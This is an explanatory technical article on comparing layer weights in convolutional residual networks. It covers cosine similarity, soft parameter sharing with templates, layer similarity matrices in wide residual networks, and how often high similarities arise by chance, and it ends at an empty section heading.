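# Finding redundant and recurrent layers in convolutional networks by comparing their weights

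## What it means for two layers to be alike

A convolutional neural network is a program, used mostly on images, that turns its input into an answer through a long series of learned steps called layers. Training adjusts the numbers inside each layer, but usually nothing in the process requires the layers to differ, so two of them may end up doing nearly the same job. One way to look for such a pair is to compare the layers' numbers directly, without running the network. This requires care with the word "alike", which can mean at least four different things.

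### Layers, channels and stages

An image enters the network as a stack of grids called channels, for instance one each for red, green and blue. Deeper in the network, the channels hold computed features instead of colours and are also called feature maps. A convolutional layer makes new channels from old ones using kernels, which are small grids of learned numbers, typically 3 by 3. It slides a kernel across an input channel, multiplies the kernel's numbers by the values underneath at each position, and adds up the products. To make one output channel, it does this with a separate kernel for each input channel and sums the results position by position.

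*A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) works through a layer with two input channels and three output channels. The layer needs six 3 × 3 kernels, one for each pair of input and output channels, so it has 54 numbers in all. These numbers form the layer's weight tensor, whose size is output channels × input channels × kernel height × kernel width. Between convolutions, the network applies a nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

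Real layers are far bigger. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) describes networks for 32 × 32 pixel images that have three stages. A stage is a run of layers with the same number of channels and the same image resolution. The resolution is 32 × 32 in the first stage, 16 × 16 in the second and 8 × 8 in the third, and the number of channels doubles each time. At width factor 10, the stages have 160, 320 and 640 channels. A typical layer in the first stage then has 160 × 160 × 3 × 3 = 230,400 weights, and one in the last stage has about 3.7 million. Stages matter here because two weight tensors can be compared number by number only if they have the same size.

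Most of these networks also use batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced in *Batch Normalization* to speed up training. For each channel, it subtracts the mean of the values and divides by their standard deviation, both computed over all positions and all images in the current batch. It then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. After training, a fixed mean and variance replace the batch's own.

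If you multiply all the weights of a convolution by the same positive number, a normalisation step right after it divides that number out, provided the mean and variance are recomputed. The overall size of the weights therefore doesn't affect what the layer does. The normalisation step's learned scale and shift do affect it, but they are not part of the weight tensor.

### Residual blocks and loops

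Many deep networks group their layers into residual blocks. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) defines the block by the formula y = F(x) + x, which adds the block's result F(x) to its input x. F is typically two convolutions with a nonlinearity between them. The channels between the two convolutions are hidden channels, which no other block takes as input.

*Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) works out what this means for a stack of blocks. If nothing but addition happens on the path from one block to the next, the features at any depth equal the features at the start plus the sum of everything the blocks in between have added. This is exact only within a stage, because a change in the number of channels needs a different kind of shortcut. The running total is called the residual stream, a term common in research on transformers,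 the architecture behind current language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes transformer components that read from the stream and write to it. *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2024) applies the term to a small convolutional network, where a block leaves some channels of the stream unchanged, overwrites others, and mixes old and new content in the rest.

A recurrent network applies one layer, or a short run of layers, repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. Unrolling the network means writing out the repetitions as separate layers with the same weights. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) explain in *Going in circles is the way forward* that any recurrent network that runs for a finite number of steps can be unrolled into a feed-forward network, in which information passes through each layer only once.

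Going the other way takes luck, or design. Consider three residual blocks with weights W₁, W₂ and W₃:

x₁ = x₀ + F(x₀; W₁)

x₂ = x₁ + F(x₁; W₂)

x₃ = x₂ + F(x₂; W₃)

If all three sets of weights equal one set W, the three lines become one instruction, "replace x by x + F(x; W)", carried out three times. The three-block network is therefore an unrolled loop. A loop can also contain more than one block. If four blocks have W₁ = W₃ and W₂ = W₄, they amount to a two-block loop that runs twice. Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, pointed out this equivalence and conjectured that ordinary residual networks work well because they approximate such loops. The equivalence is exact only when the weights are equal, and van Bergen and Kriegeskorte stress that not every deep feed-forward network compresses into a recurrent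 one.

When Liao and Poggio made every pass through the loop use the same normalisation statistics, performance generally got worse, and it recovered when each pass had its own mean and standard deviation. So in a working loop, "the same layer" often means the same convolution weights with separate normalisation for each pass, which makes it a slightly different function each time.

### Cosine similarity

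Two layers that learn their weights independently will hardly ever match exactly, so comparing them requires a measure of how close they are. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For example, the inner product of (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 1) is 1×2 + 2×2 + 2×1 = 8. Each vector has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so their cosine similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. Doubling the second vector to (4, 4, 2) doubles both the inner product and that vector's length, so the similarity doesn't change. The first vector has a similarity of 0 with (2, 1, −2), which is perpendicular to it, and −1 with (−1, −2, −2), which points in the opposite direction. The same calculation works for two layers once the numbers in each weight tensor are written in one long row, giving vectors of 230,400 numbers instead of three.

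Ignoring length makes sense for a convolution followed directly by normalisation. It makes less sense for the last convolution of a residual block in the design of He and colleagues, because its output is added directly to the residual stream. Doubling that convolution's weights doubles the block's contribution but doesn't change the cosine.

### Four meanings of "alike"

Two layers of a network can be alike in several senses. Their weights may be similar. They may compute similar functions, meaning that they would return similar results whenever both received the same input. They may produce similar outputs when the network runs on actual images, with each layer working on whatever input reaches it. Or the network may do just as well with one of them removed. These senses are easy to confuse, and none guarantees any of the others.

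A small example shows that two layers can have the same weights and compute the same function, yet produce dissimilar outputs and both be necessary. The network's residual stream holds two numbers and starts at (1, 0) on all its data. Block A copies the two numbers into two hidden channels and applies the ReLU. It then adds to the stream (−1, 1) times the first hidden channel plus (1, 1) times the second. The network applies A twice. The first pass adds (−1, 1), which takes the stream to (0, 1), and the second adds (1, 1), which takes it to (1, 2). The outputs of the two passes have a cosine similarity of 0, and dropping either pass leaves the stream at (0, 1) instead of (1, 2).

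Block B is block A with its hidden channels swapped. The first convolution outputs them in the opposite order and the second takes them in that order, so the swaps cancel and B adds exactly what A adds for every input. But the cosine between the two blocks' weights is 0 for both convolutions. Written in a row, the first convolution's weights are (1, 0, 0, 1) in A and (0, 1, 1, 0) in B, and the second's are (−1, 1, 1, 1) in A and (1, −1, 1, 1) in B.

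If a copy of A has a normalisation shift of −2 on its hidden channels, the ReLU sets those channels to zero unless the stream holds a number above 2. Placed after A, this copy adds nothing and could be removed, even though its weights are identical to A's. A copy of B with the same shift also adds nothing.

The last pair has one hidden channel per block. Block C adds the first number in the stream to the second if the first is positive. Block D adds the second number to itself if it is positive. Starting from (1, 0), C adds (0, 1) and then D adds (0, 1), so their outputs are identical and the stream ends at (1, 2). But the blocks read different channels, and D would add nothing if given C's input, (1, 0). The network needs both blocks to reach (1, 2).

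| Blocks in order | Similar weights? | Similar functions? | Similar outputs on the data? | Second block removable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | yes | yes | no | no |
| A, B | no | yes | no | no |
| A, shifted A | yes | no | no | yes |
| A, shifted B | no | no | no | yes |
| C, D | not in the first convolution | no | yes | no |

Every network with hidden channels permits swaps like the one in block B. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that this is because a layer's output is a sum over hidden units, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) extends the point to convolutions, where whole channels can be reordered but the numbers inside a kernel cannot. A block with 160 hidden channels therefore has 160! equivalent orderings, a number with 285 digits. No single block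 can reorder the channels of the residual stream, because all the blocks in a stage share them.

Scale causes a similar problem. If a hidden unit uses a ReLU, multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Doing this to only one unit changes the direction of the layer's weight vector, and therefore the cosine. A low cosine between two separately learned layers is thus weak evidence that they do different things.

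A high cosine is better evidence that two layers are alike, but it doesn't prove it. Layers with identical weights and identical normalisation compute the same function, but layers with nearly identical weights can compute very different ones. For example, the weight vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, but if the first input is zero on all the real data, they give results of opposite sign.

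*Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025), a study of image-processing transformers, also notes that layers can produce similar features through entirely different computations, and that equivalent computations can produce features that look dissimilar. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) adds that two whole networks may agree on a set of inputs only because those inputs are easy, and disagree on unusual ones. Any claim that outputs are similar therefore applies only to the data used to compare them.

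### Redundancy and recurrence

When two layers have similar weights, one may be redundant or recurrent. It is redundant if it adds little, like the shifted copy of A, and recurrent if it repeats useful work, like the second pass of A itself. The cosine of the weights is 1 in both cases, so weight similarity alone does not distinguish them.

Residual networks can be expected to have some redundancy. Zagoruyko and Komodakis observe that nothing forces a block to learn anything, since the signal can bypass it through the shortcut. Training might then leave only a few useful blocks, or many that each contribute a little. Removing a redundant layer saves memory and computation. Recurrent layers can share one set of weights, which saves memory, but the network still has to run every pass.

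The same operation can produce different results when it is repeated. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) studies a transformer that applies the same block at every depth. The weights never change, so any difference between steps must come from the changing state that the block receives. If a loop has settled, so that another pass barely alters the state, that pass is both recurrent and redundant.

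The distinction determines what remains to be explained about how a network works. A redundant layer needs little explanation. In a recurrent group, there is one operation to understand instead of several, and the main question is what it does when applied to its own output. Jacobs and colleagues look for this hidden simplicity partly because safety-critical uses require networks whose computation people can inspect.

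In *Learning Implicitly Recurrent CNNs Through Parameter Sharing*, Savarese and Maire (2019) trained networks with soft sharing to make repeated layers easier to find. In this scheme, each layer's weights are a mixture of shared templates, so two layers with equal mixing coefficients have equal weights. Savarese and Maire then compared the coefficients of every pair of layers in a layer similarity matrix and turned groups of closely matching layers into explicit loops.

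## Building layers from shared templates

Researchers had put loops into convolutional networks before 2019, but they chose in advance which layers would repeat. *ShaResNet* (Boulch, 2017) made residual blocks at the same resolution share some of their convolutions. With this sharing, a 152-layer network needed only 106 separate convolutional layers and had 39% fewer parameters (learned numbers), and it lost less than 0.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. This is hard sharing, in which two layers either have identical weights or share none.

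Trial and error is a poor way to find the best pattern of hard sharing. Savarese (2025) explains in *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* that if L layers each take their weights from a pool of k tensors, there are kᴸ possible patterns. Six layers and four tensors already give 4,096, and judging any one pattern means training a network with it. Ordinary training can't search the patterns either, because it works by small adjustments and hard sharing has no intermediate steps between using one tensor and using another. Soft sharing adds the intermediate steps that ordinary training needs.

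### Mixing the templates

In soft sharing, a group of layers has a common bank of k templates, each a learned tensor of the same size as one layer's weights. Each layer also has a coefficient vector, which is a list of k learned numbers. The weights of layer i are

W(i) = α₁(i) T(1) + α₂(i) T(2) + … + αₖ(i) T(k)

or, for short, W(i) = Σⱼ αⱼ(i) T(j). Here T(j) is template j, and αⱼ(i) is the amount of it that goes into layer i. The amounts can be negative and don't have to add up to 1. For instance, if T(1) = (1, 0, 2) and T(2) = (0, 1, −1), a layer with coefficients (2, 1) has the weights (2, 1, 3). If every coefficient vector consisted of a single 1 and otherwise zeros, each layer would use one template unchanged, and the result would be hard sharing.

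There is a second way to look at the same formula. A convolution only multiplies and adds, so it makes no difference whether you mix the templates and then convolve the input x once, or convolve x with every template and then mix the results:

W(i) ∗ x = Σⱼ αⱼ(i) (T(j) ∗ x)

where ∗ stands for convolution. Seen this way, the group has k template layers that are available at every depth, and the coefficients set how much of each one's output to use. Savarese and Maire describe the template layers as global feature extractors. The equality holds for the convolution alone, since normalisation and the ReLU are not linear.

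Mixing the weights before the convolution takes much less computation. For a layer with 921,600 weights and a 16 × 16 feature map, the convolution takes about 236 million multiplications per image (921,600 × 256 positions). Mixing four templates takes 3.7 million, and the network does this only once per batch of images.

Templates and coefficients train together by gradient descent. For each layer, the training procedure computes a gradient G(i), a tensor that records how the network's error would change if each weight in W(i) rose slightly. In an ordinary network, the weights then move a small step against G(i). With soft sharing the weights are no longer free to move by themselves, so the procedure has to pass the gradient on to the numbers they come from. The poster that Savarese and Maire presented with their paper gives the two rules:

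gradient for T(j) = Σᵢ αⱼ(i) G(i)

gradient for αⱼ(i) = ⟨T(j), G(i)⟩

The first rule adds up the gradients of all the layers in the group, each multiplied by that layer's coefficient for the template. In the second, the angle brackets mean the inner product. A coefficient grows if adding more of its template would move the layer's weights in a direction that lowers the error.

Putting the rules together shows how the layers affect one another. In one small step of plain gradient descent, the updates to the templates change W(i) in proportion to

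Σₗ ⟨α(i), α(l)⟩ G(l)

where l runs over every layer in the group, including i. Another layer's gradient thus counts in proportion to the inner product of the two coefficient vectors. If the vectors point the same way, each layer also gets the other's corrections, and if they are perpendicular, neither does. This fits the claim on the poster that sharing speeds up learning for layers with similar functions. Nothing locks two such layers together, though. Each coefficient vector follows its own layer's gradient, so two layers that start out alike can drift apart.

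### Aligning k numbers instead of millions

If two layers in a group have equal coefficients, they have equal weights, because they mix the same templates in the same amounts. If one layer's coefficients are a multiple of the other's, its weights are the same multiple of the other's weights. In the small example above, doubling the coefficients from (2, 1) to (4, 2) doubles the weights from (2, 1, 3) to (4, 2, 6).

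This makes it much easier for training to produce repeated layers. With four templates, only four pairs of numbers have to match for two layers of the size just mentioned to match, compared with 921,600 pairs in an ordinary network. Savarese and Maire consider a match across all 921,600 pairs unlikely in practice.

Shared templates also reduce the problem of reordered hidden channels, which can make the weights of two equivalent blocks look unrelated. In a soft-shared group, a reordered copy of a layer usually needs its own templates. When there are few templates, two layers make better use of them by sharing the same ones, which also gives their channels the same order.

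Different sets of templates can produce the same layer weights. For example, you could double the first template and halve every layer's first coefficient without changing any layer's weights. Savarese proves more generally that you can transform the templates by any invertible k × k matrix and leave the network unchanged by making a matching change to the coefficients. Equal coefficient vectors remain equal under any such change, but the angle between unequal ones generally changes.

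### Which layers can share

Layers can share templates only if their weight tensors have the same shape. Savarese and Maire start from the three-stage wide residual networks of Zagoruyko and Komodakis. In a network with L layers, each stage has (L − 4)/3 convolutions on its main path, or eight when L is 28. The first has a different shape because its input comes from the previous stage, which has fewer channels. The second has the same shape as the rest, but Savarese and Maire exclude the whole first block, which contains both. The remaining six convolutions in each stage form a group with its own templates.

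A group contains both convolutions of each residual block, the one that reads from the residual stream and the one that writes to it. In stage 2, both map 320 channels to 320, so they use the same templates despite their different roles.

SWRN-L-w-k stands for a shared wide residual network with L layers, width factor w and k templates per group. SWRN 28-10-2, for example, has two templates for each group of six layers. When the last number is missing, there are as many templates as layers, so SWRN 28-10 has six per group. It has the same capacity as the ordinary WRN 28-10, since six independent templates can be mixed into any six weight tensors.

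ImageNet networks need more groups. WRN 50-2 has four stages with 3, 4, 6 and 3 bottleneck blocks. In each block, a 1 × 1 convolution reduces the number of channels, a 3 × 3 convolution keeps it the same, and another 1 × 1 convolution restores it. In the first stage, the channels go from 256 to 128 and back to 256. The two 1 × 1 convolutions have the same number of weights, 32,768, but one tensor is 128 × 256 and the other is 256 × 128, so they can't share templates. Three types of layer in four stages make 12 groups. Savarese's thesis again leaves out the first block of each stage, so the groups in the four stages contain two, three, five and two layers each, respectively.

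### Starting and training the coefficients

In early experiments, Savarese and Maire got better results when the coefficient vectors started out orthogonal than when they drew the coefficients from a uniform or normal distribution. With as many templates as layers, all the layers' vectors can be perpendicular to each other. In the simplest case, each layer has a coefficient of 1 for its own template and 0 for the rest, so training begins with an ordinary network whose layers share nothing. With fewer templates than layers, the vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Two templates, for example, allow only two perpendicular vectors. Drawing random coefficients and setting half of them to zero worked about as well as the orthogonal start, and Savarese and Maire consider this the simplest option because each layer's vector can be drawn separately.

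They also exempt the coefficients from weight decay, which pulls parameters slightly towards zero at every training step. In *Soft Parameter Sharing*, the guide to their released code, Savarese and Maire recommend this exemption for best results.

Later work put a similar constraint on the shared weights instead. When many layers use the same weights, training repeatedly passes the error signal back through nearly the same operation, and the signal can shrink to nothing or grow uncontrollably. *Deeply Shared Filter Bases for Parameter-Efficient Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes convolutional layers that each combine a shared set of filters using their own coefficients. It counters this problem with a training penalty that keeps the shared filters perpendicular to one another and of length 1.

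### Counting the parameters

Stage 2 of WRN 28-10 has 320 channels. Each layer in the group has 320 × 320 × 3 × 3 = 921,600 weights, so the six layers have 5,529,600 in total. With soft sharing, the group has k templates of 921,600 numbers each and six coefficient vectors of k numbers each, for a total of k × (921,600 + 6) parameters.

| Templates in the group | Learned numbers | Share of the ordinary group |
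|---|---|---|
| 1 | 921,606 | 17% |
| 2 | 1,843,212 | 33% |
| 4 | 3,686,424 | 67% |
| 6 | 5,529,636 | 100% |

The coefficients add almost nothing. Even with six templates, the group has only 36 more numbers than six ordinary layers.

Across all three stages, the layers that can share have about 29.0 million of the network's 36.5 million weights. Using one template per group cuts those 29.0 million to 4.8 million, which brings the network's total to about 12 million. Three quarters of the saving comes from stage 3, which has the largest layers. The layers outside the groups limit how small the network can get. In *Neural Parameter Allocation Search*, Plummer, Dryden and colleagues (2020) point out that this kind of sharing can't shrink WRN 28-10 below a third of its original size, or WRN 50-2 below 58%. Sharing also doesn't reduce the computation needed to run the network.

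### Accuracy with as many templates as layers

Savarese and Maire tested the scheme on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 60,000 small colour images sorted into 10 and 100 classes. They trained each network on 50,000 images for 200 epochs (passes through the data), with random crops and horizontal flips, and measured the error on the other 10,000. The figures for shared networks are averages of five runs. They trained some networks with dropout, which randomly set values inside the network to zero with a probability of 0.3.

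| Network | Templates per group | Parameters | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN 28-10 | no sharing | 36M | 4.00% | 19.25% |
| WRN 28-10, dropout | no sharing | 36M | 3.89% | 18.85% |
| SWRN 28-10 | 6 | 36M | 3.74% | 18.78% |
| SWRN 28-10, dropout | 6 | 36M | 3.88% | 18.43% |
| SWRN 28-10-2, dropout | 2 | 17M | 3.75% | 18.66% |
| SWRN 28-10-1 | 1 | 12M | 4.01% | 19.73% |

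With six templates per group and no dropout, soft sharing lowered the error by 0.26 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.47 on CIFAR-100. Because the shared and ordinary networks have the same capacity, Savarese and Maire conclude that soft sharing helps training find better weights. The evidence for this is modest. With dropout, the gain on CIFAR-10 almost disappears, though on CIFAR-100 it is still 0.42 points. The figures for the ordinary networks are also identical to the medians over five runs that Zagoruyko and Komodakis published in 2016, so they probably come from that paper. If so, different people trained the shared and ordinary networks, using different code.

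The ImageNet experiment had the same design, with as many templates as layers in each of the 12 groups. Savarese and Maire trained on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes and tested on 50,000, without adjusting any training settings for the shared network. The shared network's top-1 error, the share of images for which its top-ranked class is wrong, was 21.74%, against 22.0% for the ordinary WRN 50-2. Its top-5 error, the share for which the right class is not among the five ranked highest, was 5.95%, against 6.05%. These differences are small, and Zagoruyko and Komodakis had reported a top-1 error of 21.9% for the same ordinary architecture, so more than a third of the top-1 gain could be variation in the baseline. Both networks have 69 million parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether ImageNet networks have more weights than they need.

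### What one template shows about redundancy

SWRN 28-10-1, one of the CIFAR networks with fewer templates, has a third of the parameters of WRN 28-10, and its CIFAR-10 error is 0.01 points higher, or one image in 10,000. Within each stage, six convolutions in a row share a single weight tensor, whether they read from the residual stream or write to it. These layers can differ only in their normalisation and in the one coefficient that scales each layer's weights.

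Sharing templates raises error more on CIFAR-100, where the one-template network's error is 0.48 points higher than the ordinary network's. Plummer and colleagues later adapted the released code and trained the networks again on CIFAR-100, also averaging five runs. They used a different training recipe that included cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each training image. Their ordinary WRN 28-10 had an error of 19.44%. The shared version with about a third of the parameters, the size of the one-template network, had an error of 20.48%, about a full point higher. The version with a little under half the parameters, the size of the two-template network, had an error of 20.04%, which is 0.6 points higher than the ordinary network's.

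Two templates do nearly as well as six in the original experiments, including in wider networks. At width factors 10, 14 and 18, all with dropout, going from six templates to two changed the CIFAR-10 error by −0.13, +0.02 and −0.05 points. On CIFAR-100 the error rose each time, by 0.23, 0.12 and 0.32 points. In the widest network, the change reduced the number of parameters from 118 million to 55 million.

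These results show that WRN 28-10 has far more independent weights than CIFAR-10 requires, partly because the network is large for the task. Zagoruyko and Komodakis reported errors of 4.27% and 20.43% for an ordinary WRN 16-8 with 11 million parameters, also trained without dropout. The one-template network has lower errors on both datasets with about the same number of parameters, but it is deeper and wider, so it does more computation. If the extra computation is acceptable, reusing weights therefore seems a better use of 12 million parameters than building a smaller network.

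Savarese and Maire suggest that standard networks may need so many parameters partly because they have no way to reuse an operation. That is plausible, but it concerns what networks could do with fewer weights. The result doesn't show that the ordinary WRN 28-10 had already learned six equal layers in each stage, because two networks can reach the same error even if one has equal layers and the other has different ones. It also doesn't show that any of the six layers can be removed, since the shared network still runs all of them.

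With only one template, the layers are equal by construction, so their similarity is not evidence of what training favours. With two or more, each layer can learn its own mixture of templates, and some of these mixtures may or may not end up the same.

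## Computing and reading the layer similarity matrix

After a network has trained with two or more templates per group, its coefficient vectors show which layers have ended up with the same mixture. To compare them all at once, Savarese and Maire use a layer similarity matrix (LSM), a table with one row and one column for each layer in the group. The entry in row i and column j is

S(i, j) = |⟨α(i), α(j)⟩| / (‖α(i)‖ ‖α(j)‖)

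Here ‖α(i)‖ is the length of layer i's coefficient vector, so the entry is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between the two vectors. It ranges from 0 for perpendicular vectors to 1 for vectors that lie on the same line. The diagonal is all 1s because each layer is compared with itself. The matrix is symmetric, so six layers give 15 distinct pairs and ten layers give 45.

A three-stage network has three separate matrices, because coefficients for different templates are not comparable. Savarese and Maire print them as greyscale images, with white for 1 and black for 0.

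### Why the measure ignores length and sign

Dividing by the lengths loses nothing when a normalisation step directly follows the convolution, because that step cancels the overall size of the weights. *Norm matters* (2018) shows that the size cancels separately for each output channel.

Negating a layer's weights, however, does change what the layer does. If the normalised output at some position is 1.5, negating the weights makes it −1.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. Savarese and Maire take the absolute value anyway, because two layers with opposite weights can still use one weight tensor if the network multiplies the input of one of them by −1. If a normalisation step with its own learned scale comes next, flipping the sign of that scale has the same effect. An entry of 1 therefore means that two layers could share a weight tensor, up to a change of scale and sign, but they may still compute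 different functions.

Length still matters for the second convolution of each block, because its output goes straight into the residual stream. Wide residual networks use what is known as the pre-activation design, in which normalisation and the ReLU come before each convolution:

normalise → ReLU → first convolution → normalise → ReLU → second convolution → add to the residual stream

The next block does normalise what it reads, but that step rescales the running total and not the separate contributions to it.

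*Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) counts both kinds of weight in a small residual network with 176,178 parameters. For 73,728 of them, you can rescale any one output channel without affecting the result. Another 100,824, including the second convolution of every block, are invariant only if you rescale everything that feeds a stage's residual stream by the same factor. Even the channel-by-channel invariance is approximate, because batch normalisation adds a small constant to the variance before dividing, and the weakest channel in the network was far from invariant.

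The lengths of the coefficient vectors are thus worth keeping alongside the matrix, at least for the second convolutions.

### From coefficients to matrix

Take a group of four layers with two templates, whose coefficients after training are as follows.

| Layer | Coefficients | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 |
| 2 | (12, −5) | 13 |
| 3 | (6, 8) | 10 |
| 4 | (−4, 3) | 5 |

For layers 1 and 2, the inner product is 3×12 + 4×(−5) = 16. Dividing by 5 × 13 gives 16/65, or about 0.25. For layers 2 and 4, the inner product is 12×(−4) + (−5)×3 = −63. Dropping the sign and dividing by 13 × 5 gives 63/65, or about 0.97. The other pairs work the same way.

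| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 | 1 |

Each coefficient in layer 3 is exactly twice the corresponding one in layer 1, so the two layers have a similarity of 1 and identical rows in the similarity matrix. Layers 2 and 4 nearly match, except that their signs are opposite.

Two vectors with a similarity of 0.97 still differ noticeably. If you replace one vector with the best multiple of the other, the error has a length of √(1 − S²) times that of the original vector, where S is the similarity. The error is about 24% of the original length at a similarity of 0.97, 14% at 0.99 and 60% at 0.8. Savarese and Maire were willing to tie some layers together even at 0.8.

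### Blocks, stripes and chessboards

Repetition in a network shows up as a pattern in the matrix. The sketches below are for six layers, with 1 for a close match and a dot for anything lower.

```
AAABBB           ABABAB           ABCABC

1 1 1 . . .      1 . 1 . 1 .      1 . . 1 . .
1 1 1 . . .      . 1 . 1 . 1      . 1 . . 1 .
1 1 1 . . .      1 . 1 . 1 .      . . 1 . . 1
. . . 1 1 1      . 1 . 1 . 1      1 . . 1 . .
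. . . 1 1 1      1 . 1 . 1 .      . 1 . . 1 .
. . . 1 1 1      . 1 . 1 . 1      . . 1 . . 1
```

The letters give the order of the operations. When one layer repeats several times in a row, the matrix has a solid square on the diagonal. A loop of two layers produces a chessboard pattern, and a loop of three produces diagonal stripes three places apart.

Repeated rows are often easier to spot than single bright entries. If two coefficient vectors lie on the same line, every other vector makes the same angle with both, up to sign, so their rows agree in every column. The entry for the pair itself still needs checking, because two layers that resemble nothing else in the group both have rows of small numbers, even if they don't resemble each other.

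In Savarese and Maire's networks, the most common match is between layers i and i + 2, which gives the similarity matrix a chessboard pattern. The matching layers are two apart because each block has two convolutions. Sharing starts with the second block of each stage, so the odd-numbered layers of a group are the first convolutions of their blocks and the even-numbered layers are the second. Layers i and i + 2 therefore hold the same place in successive blocks, and a complete chessboard means that the whole block repeats.

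A match between an odd and an even layer would be more surprising, because the first convolution turns stream channels into hidden channels and the second turns them back. One weight tensor could do both only if each hidden channel worked with the same weights as the stream channel of the same number. This is possible, since the one-template network works under that constraint, but the chessboard patterns suggest that training doesn't arrive at this solution when there are enough templates to avoid it.

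SWRN 28-10-4, trained on CIFAR-10, has the simplest version of the pattern. In its second stage, the matrix for the six sharing layers consists of two rows that alternate three times. The second stage of SWRN 40-8-8, which has ten sharing layers and eight templates, is more complicated. Savarese and Maire match layers 5 and 6 with 3 and 4, layers 7 and 8 with 1 and 2, and layers 9 and 10 with 3 and 4. If layers 1 and 2 are block A and layers 3 and 4 are block B, the stage runs A, B, B, A, B, which is not a plain loop. Matched layers always have the same position within their blocks.

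Savarese also shows matrices for a 100-layer network that learned to mark the shortest paths between two points on a grid. After training, one large set of layers had become similar to one another, and most of the rest formed a second set, so the matrix had large rectangular blocks instead of a chessboard pattern. In a 22-layer network for the same task, every 3 × 3 convolution has its own shortcut, so all of them play the same role. If the 100-layer network has the same design, you would expect no chessboard. However, Savarese and Maire's poster uses this network to illustrate training with a penalty that encourages similar layers, so the penalty may have produced some of the blocks.

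### Five seeds and 200 epochs

A pattern in one trained network might be due only to its random starting weights. Savarese and Maire therefore trained SWRN 40-8-8 on CIFAR-10 five times with different random seeds. The 15 matrices (three stages, five runs) differ in which layers match, but in every run some off-diagonal entries are close to 1, and the matches are typically between layers i and i + 2.

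The particular loop in a given run, such as A, B, B, A, B, is thus specific to that network and not required by CIFAR-10, since other runs handle the same task with other arrangements. Across runs, blocks tend to repeat within the network, but the evidence is limited to one architecture on one dataset and consists of images, without averages or counts of matching pairs.

The pattern also appears early in training. Savarese and Maire show one run's matrices after epochs 1, 5, 25, 50 and 200. They write that many patterns are visible after five epochs. Most of the final pattern is visible by epoch 25, and the matrices at epoch 50 are almost indistinguishable from the final ones. According to their poster, folding is possible after 2% of the training iterations, which would be epoch 4.

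The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, stays at its initial value until epoch 60 and then drops to a fifth of that value. Smaller steps may help preserve the pattern after that, but they can't explain why it had settled by epoch 50.

Normalisation may explain part of it. If a layer's scale has no effect, lengthening its coefficient vector doesn't change the error, so the gradient is perpendicular to the vector and each small step makes the vector slightly longer. *Norm matters* shows that the gradient of such a layer's weights shrinks in proportion as the weights grow, and the same reasoning applies to the coefficients. The coefficients are exempt from weight decay, so nothing shortens them again, and each step turns them less as they grow. The matrix would then change more and more slowly even if training had no preference for repeated layers. This applies only to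 the first convolution of each block, because the scale of the second does have an effect.

### What chance alone produces

A similarity of 0.6 between two layers means little if random coefficients would have produced it too. The similarity expected by chance depends on the number of coefficients in each vector. Two random lines in a plane often point in fairly similar directions, but in a space with many dimensions they are almost always nearly perpendicular.

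Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact distribution of the angle θ between two random directions in p dimensions. Its density is proportional to (sin θ)ᵖ⁻². With p = 2, every angle is equally likely. As p grows, the angles crowd around 90 degrees. Averaging |cos θ| over this distribution gives

mean similarity = Γ(p/2) / (√π Γ((p + 1)/2))

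where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large p, this is very close to √(2/(πp)). To find how often chance produces a similarity above a given level, it is easier to work with the distribution of the cosine itself. *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism and Improved Low-Dimensional Mechanisms* (2026) gives its density at the value u as proportional to (1 − u²) raised to the power (p − 3)/2. The table applies both formulas.

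| Numbers in each vector | Mean similarity | Pairs above 0.8 | Pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 41% | 29% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 10% | 3.7% |
| 8 | 0.29 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 921,600 | 0.0008 | practically none | practically none |

The last row is for two complete weight tensors from stage 2 of WRN 28-10, treated as random directions. Their cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.001, so even a value of 0.01 would be almost ten standard deviations from zero. In a network with two templates, by contrast, the average cosine is 0.64.

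The more pairs there are, the more high similarities will occur by chance. A group of ten layers with eight templates has 45 pairs, and if the directions were random, an average of 0.43 pairs would have a similarity above 0.8. Across three stages, that comes to 1.3 pairs per network, so a single entry of 0.8 in SWRN 40-8-8 is not evidence that two layers are related. But Savarese and Maire tie six pairs in the second stage alone, some with similarities close to 1, which chance doesn't explain.

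SWRN 28-10-4 has fewer templates, so its layers are more likely to match by chance. If their directions were random, an average of 1.6 of the 15 pairs in each stage would have a similarity above 0.8. A full chessboard requires layers 3 and 5 to match layer 1, and layers 4 and 6 to match layer 2. If a match means a similarity above 0.9, the probability of all four matches is 0.037⁴, or about two in a million, so the regular pattern is much stronger evidence than any single high similarity.

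### Why the matrix cannot start as the identity

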